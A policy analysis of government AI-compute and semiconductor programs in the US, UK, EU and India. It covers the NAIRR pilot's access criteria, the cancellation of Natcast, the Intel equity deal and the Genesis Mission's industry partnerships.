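The pilot promises equitable access regardless of an institution's size or type, but its six review criteria include neither. The criteria are the project's fit with the pilot's focus areas, its readiness, its feasibility, its need for the resources, the team's experience and the quality of the estimate. Need could help a poorly equipped college, but readiness and experience are more likely to help universities whose researchers have used large machines before. These criteria are sensible if the goal is to keep the chips from sitting idle rather than to bring in new users.

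In 2025, NSF added a simpler route for beginners, called "Start-Up" allocations. These are for small projects, not specifically for start-up companies, and last up to three months. Reviewers decide on applications within two weeks. Applicants can use the allocations to test their software and collect the evidence that a full proposal requires.

For each award, the pilot publishes the lead researcher's name and affiliation, the project's title and abstract, and the resources allocated. An outsider could use this list to work out which universities receive the most, but not whether those universities also submitted the most applications, or who was turned down.

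### Who has received it

The number of users has grown quickly. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across every state. The projects included a model that identifies crop pests from photographs, a system for planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a study of whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

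These totals are weak evidence of whether access became more equal, because a program could reach every state and still give most of its computing to a few dozen universities. Allen and Taufer found that pattern on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023, when researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and received about three-quarters of the computing time. Their figures show what tends to happen when a resource is open to everyone but some applicants have more staff, experience and time. The figures mostly predate the pilot, so they cannot show whether it has done better.

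NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the pilot in one subject area, asking either what lessons it offered for a full-scale program or what early results it had produced. Neither question covers how the computing was divided. An evaluator could learn more about that by comparing successful applicants with rejected ones and checking how many of the rejected teams found computing elsewhere.

The NAIRR Pilot's priorities also changed. In its first call for projects, it gave preference to work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways to control bias and align systems with "societal values". Health care and the environment came next. By September 2025, the focus areas began with AI for scientific discovery, followed by automation and simulation. Interpretability, security and trust remained, but health and the environment no longer had their own areas. NSF also wrote less about democratizing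 AI and more about American leadership.

This looks like mild redirection, since a new president had taken office in between and issued his own AI plan. NSF made the change without new legislation. But a research program might have broadened its subjects after a first trial anyway, and the pilot could still accept projects outside its focus areas.

### A permanent operator

NSF had planned to end the pilot in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Instead, the agency began turning the pilot into a lasting program. In September 2026 it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will coordinate suppliers, build a single website for applicants, train users and gradually take over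 work from the pilot.

The award of $7 million a year pays more for running an organization than for buying chips. The resource will still depend on machines that other federal programs buy and on what companies offer. NSF reported more than 25 private partners. In August it had also announced a program of state and regional computing hubs, which the center will link to the national resource.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the call for an operator, made the center responsible for establishing the resource's "success metrics", following goals that NSF and other agencies set. An NSF office oversees the work. An operator knows what it can measure, but it also has an interest in choosing measures it can easily meet, such as the number of people who sign up. San Diego and Texas, which coordinate the system, also supply several of the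 machines on the pilot's list, a conflict of interest that does not involve a technology company.

Congress has been slower to act than NSF. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) noted that lawmakers had not fully authorized or funded the resource. *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) would establish it in law, and the House Science Committee approved the bill in June 2026. Its supporters include an engineers' association and the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for technology companies. IBM endorsed the idea of such a law when the pilot began. Industry support is consistent with the 2021 objection, but universities also want the bill, and Congress could use it to set access rules that the pilot lacks.

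### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government pays for AI supercomputers directly, so it relies less on donations. Its AI Research Resource began with two machines, Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, backed by £250 million. In its 2025 Compute Roadmap, the government promised more than £1 billion toward the twentyfold expansion planned for 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). The resource is for universities, companies and the public sector.

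The roadmap also directed capacity toward national priorities and guaranteed access for named government units. This is more specific than the American promise to democratize access, because operators know which users to serve first. But the guarantee covers only parts of the government, so other users, including universities and small companies, will go short if demand exceeds supply. "National priorities" is also a flexible category, which ministers can use to favor health research one year and defense the next.

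Politics has also affected the supply. In 2024 a new government halted plans for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that would have cost about £900 million over five to six years, according to Davies and Vipra. The roadmap later included an Edinburgh machine again. Salmon describes long arguments between the government and its predecessor over whether anyone had allocated money for the original plan.

In November 2026 Britain's business and science department published the first evaluation of the AI Research Resource, by the consultants London Economics. It covers how the facilities were set up and their first period of operation, which gives later evaluators a baseline for measuring the expansion. Britain's earlier computing programs often lacked such a baseline.

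### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU shares its large computers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, 32 countries and three private partners. The EU provides half the money and the participating countries the other half. Davies and Vipra report that EuroHPC reserves 50% of its capacity for researchers based in the EU, while the member states decide how to allocate the rest.

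This is one of the few fixed access shares in any of these programs. It sets how much each level of government controls but does less to determine the final users, since a member state is free to divide its part among universities, agencies and companies. Research projects get free access, and start-ups and medium-sized companies can use the machines on special terms.

In 2024 the EU widened EuroHPC's mandate to include "AI factories", which combine AI supercomputers with training and support for companies. It had selected 19 by October 2025. The European Commission also proposed "AI gigafactories", which public and private investors would fund jointly. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission's legal proposal refers to the "public interest in co-investing".

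A vague public-interest mandate explains why a government might put money in, but not what the public should get back. A minister could claim that the public benefits from reserved computing time, a share of the profits, or simply having the site in Europe instead of Texas. Private investors will also expect a return, which they can earn most easily by selling capacity to paying customers. The larger the private share of the cost, the harder it becomes to reserve the machines for people who can't pay. A fixed share of chip-hours for public users, like EuroHPC's, would expose that conflict before anyone signed a contract.

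### India's subsidized chips

India first planned to build a single cluster of 10,000 AI chips with a private partner. It then switched to subsidizing approved users, who choose among private suppliers' chips and pay only part of the cost. The government planned to spend 45.7 billion rupees, or more than £400 million, over five years.

Under this approach, officials do not have to guess which chip researchers will need in three years, and suppliers bear some of the risk if demand falls. Users also get a price they can compare with the market. By late 2025 the government was advertising more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar.

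A low price does not by itself determine who benefits. Davies and Vipra list the usual recipients in one passage as researchers, nonprofits and government bodies, but in another they call the program a subsidy for Indian companies. Both groups can apply. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build an Indian language model and offered it about 4,000 chips for six months. This served the goal of a national model, but the government could instead have given a thousand researchers four chips each.

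Suppliers had to meet entry requirements, which Davies and Vipra thought favored larger, established companies. Such rules can protect users from unreliable providers, but they also limit who shares in the subsidy. Stigler would have expected established companies to want that limit. Open Cloud Compute, a project outside the government, is trying to create an alternative supply by connecting small data centers.

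### Three ways private companies benefit

Companies can benefit from public compute by selling the hardware, using the capacity or keeping the results. The evidence for each is different, although critics often treat them as one problem.

Public money reaches a small number of powerful companies through these programs, as AI Now and Data & Society warned. Hardware sales are the best-documented example. Nvidia made most of the AI chips on the American pilot's list, and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. India's subsidies pay for time on machines that private suppliers own.

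The American pilot can hardly have strengthened Nvidia's position much through sales alone. If the 1,360 newer Nvidia chips on the American list cost $30,000 each, which is only an assumption, the total would be about $41 million. Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was about $130 billion, and during a shortage it would have sold those chips to another buyer anyway. Europe's plans are much larger. At the same assumed price, the chips for a single gigafactory would cost $3 billion.

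Suppliers may gain more from the habits users form. An Intel executive, in a statement for the pilot's launch, called it "a critical step in driving usage" of AI hardware and software. In a sample proposal from Michael and Middelkoop's guide for applicants, a public data service with around a million monthly users requests $16,000 in OpenAI credits for one year. When the credits ran out, the service would have to start paying, find another donor or rebuild its software around a different model. A donation can create a customer this way, but nobody has counted how many pilot users became paying customers.

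There is also evidence of companies using public computing capacity, but it mostly consists of small-scale use or rules that allow it. EuroHPC admits companies, and NSF names start-ups and small businesses among the groups its program serves. India's large award to Sarvam is an exception. The greater fear is that big technology companies will train their models on public machines. Davies and Vipra describe this risk but give no example of it, and they found that academics were still the main users of many programs. The biggest American companies also have far more chips than any of these programs, so they have little reason to apply.

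There is the least evidence about who keeps the results. The American pilot requires projects to produce open, publishable results, so a company cannot simply use a grant of computing to develop a secret product. But in the instructions for its first call, the pilot also told researchers who expected to create commercial intellectual property to work with suppliers that could accommodate it. Companies outside a project can also build products from its published results. This is usually a benefit of open research, although large companies may be best placed to take advantage of it.

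Davies and Vipra found that governments seldom asked for a share of the profits or equity in return for computing. Most programs supported basic research, which may yield no profit for years. If governments give more capacity to companies developing products, as India has begun to do, the lack of such terms will matter more. The fear that private users will keep most of the value is reasonable but so far largely untested.

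The suppliers benefit from these programs and have had chances to influence them, but nobody has shown capture, meaning that suppliers moved a program away from its stated goal. Capture would be hard to show in the American case, because "democratize" could mean more users, more universities or less power for the largest companies.

### Whether governments had a choice of supplier

Defenders of these programs can reply that buying from dominant suppliers may be the only way to provide access. Davies and Vipra, who recommend protecting public compute from industry lobbying, accept that current market conditions may require such purchases. Most countries have no realistic prospect of making their own AI chips soon, so a government that refused to buy from the leading chip companies would leave researchers with the few chips they already had.

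AI Now and Data & Society started from nearly the same facts, including that the large companies were unavoidable, but concluded that the government should spend its money on something else. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether wider access is worth some additional dependence on those companies. A scientist who needs a hundred chips to study tumors will probably think it is, but someone who sees the companies' power over the whole field as the greatest danger may not, particularly if the research could have been done with less computing.

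The reply is stronger for chips than for clouds. The pilot's first 35 projects showed that universities and government laboratories could run the machines themselves, so renting from Amazon or Microsoft was not the only option. Clouds do have other advantages. As Etchemendy argued, their owners replace old equipment, and a researcher can rent a few chips for an afternoon. But a donor can pause its offer, while a government that owns its machines can decide for several years who uses them.

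Software makes it harder to change suppliers. Nvidia's chips depend on the company's own programming system, CUDA, and many governments rely on hardware companies to teach people how to use their products. A laboratory that has spent years writing programs for one company's chips may be reluctant to switch, even if a competitor's are cheaper. The American pilot's small Cerebras, Intel, SambaNova and Groq systems at least let researchers find out how much work switching would take.

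## The US chip research center and the Intel award, 2022 to 2026

Most countries that buy AI chips for public use cannot make their own. The United States tried to secure its supply through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factory and equipment subsidies and $11 billion for research. In August 2025 the department abandoned the largest part of the research program, a $7.4 billion agreement with the nonprofit that ran a new national research center. That month it also released Intel from the unmet milestones attached to its factory subsidies and took shares in the company.

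### What Congress required and what it left open

Congress had authorized the research center, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, in a defense law for fiscal year 2021 and provided the money a year later. The center was to research and prototype advanced chips and train workers, in order to strengthen "the economic competitiveness and security of the domestic supply chain".

The law also contains more specific duties, which auditors list in GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce had to set up the center together with the Defense Department and operate it as a consortium in which companies, the Energy Department and NSF took part. The center's research had to follow a national strategy and emphasize four technical areas:

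- assembling, testing and packaging advanced chips in the United States
- analyzing and testing materials for the next generation of chips
- automating the maintenance of chipmaking machines
- measurement techniques for security and for checking the supply chain

Commerce also had to work with the private sector to create an investment fund for start-ups, and with universities, employers and other agencies to draw more students into the field.

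Yet *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), a plan for the center from the think tank Institute for Progress, described Congress's instructions as "vague". Both descriptions are accurate. An auditor can use the list to check whether the center is working on the right subjects with the right partners, but the list gives little help with the think tank's question of what kind of research the center should do and for whom. Improving the packaging that established chipmakers already use would satisfy the law, and so would a long-shot project that might put those companies out of business. ChinaTalk's *NSTC Part 2*, by the same authors, makes a similar point about the investment fund. Congress named two kinds of measurement technology for the fund to support but did not limit it to them, and gave few instructions on how it should invest.

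The most consequential gap was that Congress did not settle whether a Commerce office, an existing institution or a new organization should run the "public private-sector consortium" it required.

The Institute for Progress welcomed that this left room for ambition but worried about industry capture. It recommended a central campus under strong leadership, and enough public money in the first five years that the center would not depend on its members' fees. Its model was Imec, a Belgian research center that began in 1984 with full government funding and now receives most of its budget from industry.

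### An independent operator

In April 2023 the Commerce Department announced that it expected a new, independent nonprofit to run the center. The department picked a five-member selection committee, which picked a board, and in October the board incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware. The nonprofit soon took the name Natcast.

People involved in the plan wanted independence for two reasons. A former member of the department's industry advisory committee told Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, that independence would protect long-term research from swings in annual budgets. Another person involved in early discussions said in IEEE Spectrum's *Natcast to Lay Off Majority of Its Staff* (2025) that research funders disappoint more applicants than they please, so their choices needed protection from politicians.

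Commerce and Natcast signed their long-term agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump returned to office. It made Natcast the operator for ten years and promised it up to $7.4 billion. In a later letter to Natcast, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (2025), wrote that the department had to pay in advance, every year and whenever Natcast met certain milestones. Government contracts usually let an agency withdraw "for convenience", without showing that the other party did anything wrong, but this agreement allowed termination only for specific reasons and under specific procedures. Lutnick objected that it constrained future administrations, though that constraint was much of its value to anyone planning ten-year research.

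Natcast signed up about 200 companies and universities. Paying members would be able to use its equipment, join its research and apply for funding. Natcast planned three facilities. It committed $825 million to the most advanced one, in Albany, New York, where members would use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest features on chips. The other two were a prototyping plant in Arizona and a design center in California.

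The Albany facility officially opened on July 14, 2025, and Natcast (2025) listed the Commerce Department among the ceremony's participants. By then, the department had already slowed the work. According to IEEE Spectrum's sources, Natcast finished its research agenda in April and expected approval within weeks, but Commerce never processed it. The department also failed to approve awards for reducing the use of persistent chemicals in chip factories.

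The center had been slow before that, too. In rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, Brady Helwig and Arrian Ebrahimi complained that in two and a half years the center had been too cautious and had let industry lead. They feared that relying on membership fees would turn it into an outsourced laboratory for large companies, but they advised against starting over because it would waste time. Ebrahimi had also worked on the Institute for Progress report, so the two works are not independent, and neither identifies a decision that industry had captured.

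### The Government Corporation Control Act

On August 25, 2025, six weeks after the ceremony in Albany, Lutnick told Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the agreement had never been valid. He relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. Congress had passed the Act after an inquiry into corporations that agencies had set up to do government work. Those corporations had operated under state law and spent federal money out of Congress's sight.

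The legal argument appears in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office had to decide whether Congress had authorized Natcast, whether Commerce had established it, and whether Natcast acted as an agency.

The office found nothing in the law that authorized a corporation for the research center beyond a general reference to a consortium. In the same legislation, Congress told the energy secretary to establish a nonprofit foundation and asked the defense secretary to study the creation of a chip manufacturing corporation. It had also expressly authorized the creation of Comsat in 1962. Because Congress had been explicit in these cases, the office presumed that it had deliberately left out a corporation for the research center.

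The office concluded that Commerce had established Natcast, even though private citizens had signed the incorporation papers. The department had chosen the people who chose the board, and it had paid for a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws and ready-to-file forms, which the trustees largely copied. Natcast acted as an agency because its only job was to spend federal money on a task that Congress had given to Commerce.

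The opinion is more convincing as a reading of the law than as a neutral judgment. The office acknowledged that it had earlier told Commerce informally that Natcast was lawful, though it had warned that the question was close and the legal risk large. It reversed its position under a new administration, at the request of a department that wanted to end the agreement, and relied on facts the department supplied. The opinion also comes from the executive branch and is not a court ruling.

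The office also noted that if Commerce kept tight control of an operator like Natcast, it might break the 1945 Act in another way, and if it gave up control, it might violate the constitutional limits on handing government power to private bodies. Officials could not easily have solved this with better bylaws, but Congress could at least have removed the objection under the 1945 Act with a sentence authorizing a nonprofit operator.

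### The charge of insider appointments

Lutnick also accused the Biden administration of filling Natcast with its own people. In a Department of Commerce press release, he called Natcast a "slush fund" that had enriched "Biden loyalists".

Some of the overlap is well documented. Donna Dubinsky had advised the previous commerce secretary on carrying out the CHIPS Act. According to the facts Commerce gave the Office of Legal Counsel, she helped write the plan for the center and choose the selection committee, which then chose her as a trustee. Hanford had been a leader of the department's industry advisory committee. Lutnick wrote that most of Natcast's executives had held positions in the department or on its advisory committee.

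Hanford answered in a letter to members on September 4. She cited several layers of government and industry oversight and the semiconductor experience of Natcast's staff, and said Natcast had delivered 119 "milestones and deliverables" to Commerce. Natcast also published an account of its work, in which it forecast overhead of 10% and claimed to evaluate research awards twice as fast as federal agencies.

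Both sides were defending their own decisions. Dubinsky designed the organization and then helped govern it, which was a conflict of interest regardless of industry experience. But Lutnick's letter gives no example of Natcast steering a grant to a friend, and Natcast had little opportunity to do so because it had drawn only about $50 million of its $7.4 billion. The overlap is also partly to be expected in a specialized field, where the people who know how to run a chip consortium are often the ones a government asks for advice. This evidence makes favoritism in appointments plausible but does not prove that Natcast was a slush fund.

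People who had worked with Natcast also disagreed about whether it was too independent. One of Zhang's sources recalled officials in both administrations arguing that Commerce had too little control. A former board member thought the department had too much control, because it could veto any of Natcast's programs. Zhang's five sources had all served on the board or overseen Natcast for the government, and all spoke anonymously.

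### What the 2026 audit found

Natcast laid off its employees and closed in September 2025. In August 2026, GAO reported that Commerce had canceled $7.8 billion in awards from the wider research program, for which Congress had provided $11 billion. Commerce had spent only $506.8 million, or about 5% of that funding. Most of this, $347.3 million, paid for research inside Commerce's own standards agency, NIST, and another $79.2 million covered administration. The canceled Natcast award accounted for $64.1 million, which went to third parties for expenses such as leases and was not recovered. Only $16.1 million had gone to other outside recipients.

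The 1945 Act explains only one of the cancellations. Commerce had also promised $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an existing nonprofit, for an institute that would build virtual copies of chip production lines. In December 2025 the department ended that award for convenience, and officials told GAO that it did not fit the administration's priorities. They gave the same reason for changing their approach to the research center. The department was redirecting the program, and the legal defect in Natcast made that easier.

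Commerce handled three awards for advanced chip packaging, worth $100 million each, less openly. Milestones give a government a reason to withhold money from a company that fails to deliver, but one recipient kept completing them from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid for them, then stopped work. Commerce terminated another award before paying anything, and the third recipient had received nothing by July 2026.

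In April 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new charter under which it would run the research center itself. GAO compared the department's efforts with the duties in the law.

| Duty | Commerce's progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up the center with the Defense Department | Named it as a member but had not yet talked to it |
| Include companies, the Energy Department and NSF | Named them as members but had not yet talked to the two agencies |
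| Follow the national research strategy | Left the strategy out of the charter |
| Emphasize the four technical areas | Allowed projects in all four |
| Create an investment fund with the private sector | Allowed investments in companies, without consulting the private sector on the fund |
| Expand academic programs | Promised to do so, without details |

Commerce had restated its duties without planning how to carry them out. GAO estimated that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning time by changing its approach. GAO asked for detailed plans and timelines within a year. Commerce agreed to this and to replacing the industry advisory committee that the law requires, which it had allowed to lapse.

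The lost time probably matters more than the $64.1 million. That sum is less than 1% of Natcast's award, so a defender of the cancellation could argue that Commerce ended a bad arrangement cheaply. But a former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had worked with the center for years before it disappeared, and that many would now decide not to take part in a replacement.

The program's research projects on measurement and related subjects survived. NIST had started 65 of them before the change, and by May 2026 it had finished one and was continuing the other 64. GAO found that NIST was working toward the law's requirements through these projects. They had no outside operator for a new administration to remove, but they may also have survived because nobody in the administration objected to them.

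### Research awards in exchange for shares

In September 2025, Commerce replaced most of its earlier plans with a single open call for proposals. Officials were particularly interested in subjects including AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. NIST staff described a "venture capital-style approach" and strongly recommended that applicants offer taxpayers a financial return, which could be shares, royalties or licenses.

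By the time of the audit, Commerce had made three new research awards totaling $900 million, and each recipient had agreed to give the government equity.

| Company | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Using AI to develop materials for chipmaking |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments |
| xLight | $150 million | A new light source for printing chips |

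SandboxAQ's award alone was nearly as large as everything Commerce had spent on the research program until then. GAO found that Commerce's public information did not explain how, if at all, the awards fit the programs Congress had required. The awards may still fit; a better light source for printing chips, for example, could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

The likely beneficiaries have changed, however. Natcast's Albany facility would have let any paying member experiment with equipment too expensive for most of them to buy. The award to xLight pays one company, in which the government now has a stake, to develop its own technology. Two former officials had predicted to Zhang that Lutnick would speed up companies' products in return for equity rather than support riskier, exploratory research. Another was less critical and said the choice depended on whether the government wanted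 quick results or a lasting institution. Congress's instructions do not settle that choice, but they require a consortium, and separate deals with companies do not create one.

Commerce kept making awards after the audit. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reported four in October, for power chips and related materials. In late November, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reported another award, of up to $38 million, to Diraq, a quantum computing company.

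### Milestones in the factory awards

The $39 billion program for factories and equipment had clearer rules. The Commerce Department paid companies as they built plants, installed machines and reached minimum levels of production. Each project had up to three kinds of date.

| Date | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|
| Anticipated completion date | None; the company can still collect the payment later |
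| Due date | The company loses the payment tied to that milestone |
| Clawback date, for the whole project | Commerce may demand back money it has already paid |

This gives a company some room for ordinary delays while protecting the public if the factory never opens. The word "may" lets Commerce choose not to recover the money.

By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, about half of them by the anticipated date and none after a due date. Another 125 were in progress. Nine of these had passed their anticipated date, but none had passed a due date. This record is good but early, since most of the difficult deadlines were still to come.

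Commerce can also renegotiate the dates. It let one company finish two projects two years later than planned and moved their clawback dates as well. The company told GAO it wanted to add a third project elsewhere that it could open sooner. That may have been a good trade for the public, but a clawback date protects taxpayers only while the department is willing to keep it.

### The Intel amendment

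Intel's original award provided up to $7.865 billion in direct funding for six projects. In August 2025 Commerce and Intel amended the award to remove every milestone the company had not yet reached. The projects would instead count as complete once Intel had incurred eligible costs equal to that maximum. Commerce found that Intel had already done so, so it considered all six projects complete on the day of the amendment.

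Intel has since received the full $7.865 billion, about 60% of what Commerce had paid out under the factory program by April 2026. It no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. Because every project is officially complete, the department also cannot claw back money over an unfinished one.

In return the government received 9.9% of Intel's shares, then worth $8.9 billion. GAO valued them at $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculated that they had peaked at about $61 billion in June and fallen to about $24 billion by early November.

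Meeting a milestone in the old terms, such as a minimum level of production, shows that a factory is making chips. The eligible costs in the new terms show only that Intel has spent money, and a company can spend billions on a factory that it later leaves half empty.

### What public goal the shares serve

The administration justifies taking equity by arguing that taxpayers who share a company's risk should also share its profits. Under an ordinary grant, shareholders keep the gains if the company prospers, while the public may get jobs and a more secure supply. Taking equity also addresses a common complaint that companies keep most of the value from public technology programs. In November, even after Intel's share price had fallen, the government's stake was worth more than two and a half times its original value.

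The previous administration had also asked for a share of profits, but to discourage companies from predicting low profits to obtain larger grants. Its agreements for 27 of 40 projects required companies to pay the government if their profits exceeded a set level, so a company that understated its prospects might have to pay later. GAO had found that officials did not expect to collect much. The terms addressed the problem in Laffont and Tirole's model, where a company knows its own finances better than the government does. Since January 2025, Commerce has removed these terms from two projects and revised them for a third, so it has not pursued financial returns consistently.

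Congress told Commerce to favor factory projects that would fill gaps in the domestic supply chain and provide a secure supply of chips for national security and important industries. A return for taxpayers is a reasonable goal, but it was not one of these priorities, and Intel's share price is a poor measure of them. If Intel closed an unprofitable American factory, the government's shares might rise in value while the country's capacity to make chips fell.

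A stronger argument would be that the country needs Intel to survive as an American manufacturer of advanced chips, and that rigid milestones could force a company short of money to build factories before it has customers for them. That would justify giving Intel more time or different milestones, as Commerce did for another company. The department could have taken the shares and still kept some test of whether Intel was making chips.

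The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is also in dispute. The law authorizes direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, and lets the secretary make agreements on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued the company's board and the Commerce Department over the stake. *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (Taylor-Kale, 2026) summarized the shareholders' claim that the government had no right to demand equity for grants it had already awarded. Taylor-Kale, a former defense official, welcomed the suit and counted about 30 government deals with companies. The 1945 Act on government corporations is probably not an obstacle, because Intel makes chips for its own customers and does not act as an agency.

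Court filings in the lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice about the deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). If so, the pressure came from the government, not from a company trying to capture the program. Intel did benefit because it no longer had to meet its milestones, but nobody has shown that it lobbied for that change. Redirection fits the evidence better than capture does. New leaders replaced a program that paid for working factories with one that also sought a financial return, and they did so without a new law.

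The stake could still make favoritism more likely. As a shareholder, the government now gains when Intel outperforms its competitors, but Commerce also subsidizes those competitors and decides whether to enforce their deadlines. Lincicome (2026) argued in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the government's holdings had grown into a large and risky portfolio.

GAO plans to examine other aspects of the Intel projects in later reports. Because Commerce no longer requires progress reports on the old milestones, the auditors will need another way to find out how much manufacturing capacity the $7.865 billion in public money has produced.

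## The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, three months after the Intel deal, President Trump told the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models in a national effort called the Genesis Mission. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Federal auditors had complained in the 1990s that the laboratories lacked clear missions.

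He created the Mission by executive order. It therefore has no founding statute, and a later president could revoke it without asking Congress.

### What the order requires

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) told the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". Researchers would use it to train AI models on the government's scientific data and to run AI agents, programs that can do research tasks such as testing a hypothesis. The platform would also connect robotic laboratories so that AI could direct physical experiments.

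Trump expected the Mission to speed up discovery, strengthen national security, secure "energy dominance", make workers more productive and increase the return on public research money. He did not rank these aims. On the same day, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) added a goal that is not in the order, to "double the productivity and impact" of American science within a decade. The order includes no measure of scientific productivity.

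The secretary's main duties are below, with deadlines calculated from the date of the order.

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify computing available from government and industry |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first data and AI models, and plan how to add outside datasets |
| July 22 (240 days) | Review the laboratories' ability to run AI-directed experiments |
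| August 21 (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, then every year | Report to the President |
| None | Set policies on who owns, licenses and commercializes results |
| None | Set rules for outside partners' access to data, models and computers |

The two duties without deadlines will have the most influence on who benefits. If a company's AI model makes a discovery using government data on a government computer, the order leaves the secretary to decide who owns the discovery, with only a general instruction that partnerships should "maximize public benefit".

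Outside users must pass strict vetting, but the order has no conflict-of-interest rule for companies that both advise the program and supply it, though ordinary federal ethics laws still apply to officials. The secretary's annual report must cover partnerships, commercialization and "measurable scientific advances". It goes to the President through his science adviser and budget office, and the order does not require the secretary to publish it or send it to Congress. Like most executive orders, it gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court.

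### Memorandums, machines and pledges

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) named the first partners within a month. They included the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

These "collaboration agreements" were memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate and, unlike contracts, do not oblige either side to deliver or pay anything. Some of the 24 already had projects with the laboratories, but others had only told the department they were interested. The department promised that any products for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they would not depend on one company's hardware. If it keeps that promise, researchers should find it easier to change suppliers.

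The supercomputers are a more concrete form of partnership. Nvidia is helping Argonne National Laboratory build two, Solstice and Equinox, with Oracle as another partner, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). AMD is working on two more with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Oak Ridge leases one of them, Lux, instead of buying it, but operates it and supplies the data, space, power and cooling.

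Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of such partnerships that "we don't go through a long process". Speed is valuable when chips go out of date within a few years. But a long process often includes competition among suppliers, and without that competition a laboratory has less assurance of getting a good price.

In February 2026 the Department of Energy launched a consortium for companies, universities and other organizations. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes "member-driven" working groups on testing AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. The consortium also promotes the department's funding calls, helps applicants find partners and tracks the success of projects. Suppliers can therefore help write standards that affect how well their own products work with the platform,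 and the consortium they belong to helps judge the results.

Members are expected to contribute computing power, expertise or AI tokens, the small units of text that companies count to measure use of their models. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that 11 companies had made pledges by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. As with the donations to the National AI Research Resource, these figures may overstate what the credits cost the companies.

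In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, Host (2026) interviewed an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks about why companies contribute. The executive called their contributions an investment after which "the revenue will flow", but also thought the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. He doesn't speak for Nvidia, but its shareholders probably expect some return on its $1 billion.

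### What the awards commit each side to

The Department of Energy announced $320 million for the platform in December 2025, then offered about $294 million in March 2026 to teams working on scientific problems. The rules for those teams are in the department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

A small team could receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. After six months the department decides whether the project is eligible for a larger award, and it expects only a small fraction of teams to win one. The larger awards last three years and are worth roughly $6 million to $15 million each. The department either pays when a team reaches a milestone or reimburses its costs.

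Companies must cover at least 20% of the cost of research and at least half the cost of demonstrations. The department expected the companies on a project to receive a combined share of up to 20% of the project's budget. Applicants did not have to join the consortium, but every large team needed a company and a national laboratory. The department "strongly encouraged" teams to include universities but did not require it.

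In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed their leaders and participants.

| | Projects led | Participating institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 14 |

Companies were the largest group of participants but led only 7% of the projects. The department had selected the projects for negotiation and could still withdraw the selections before paying anything.

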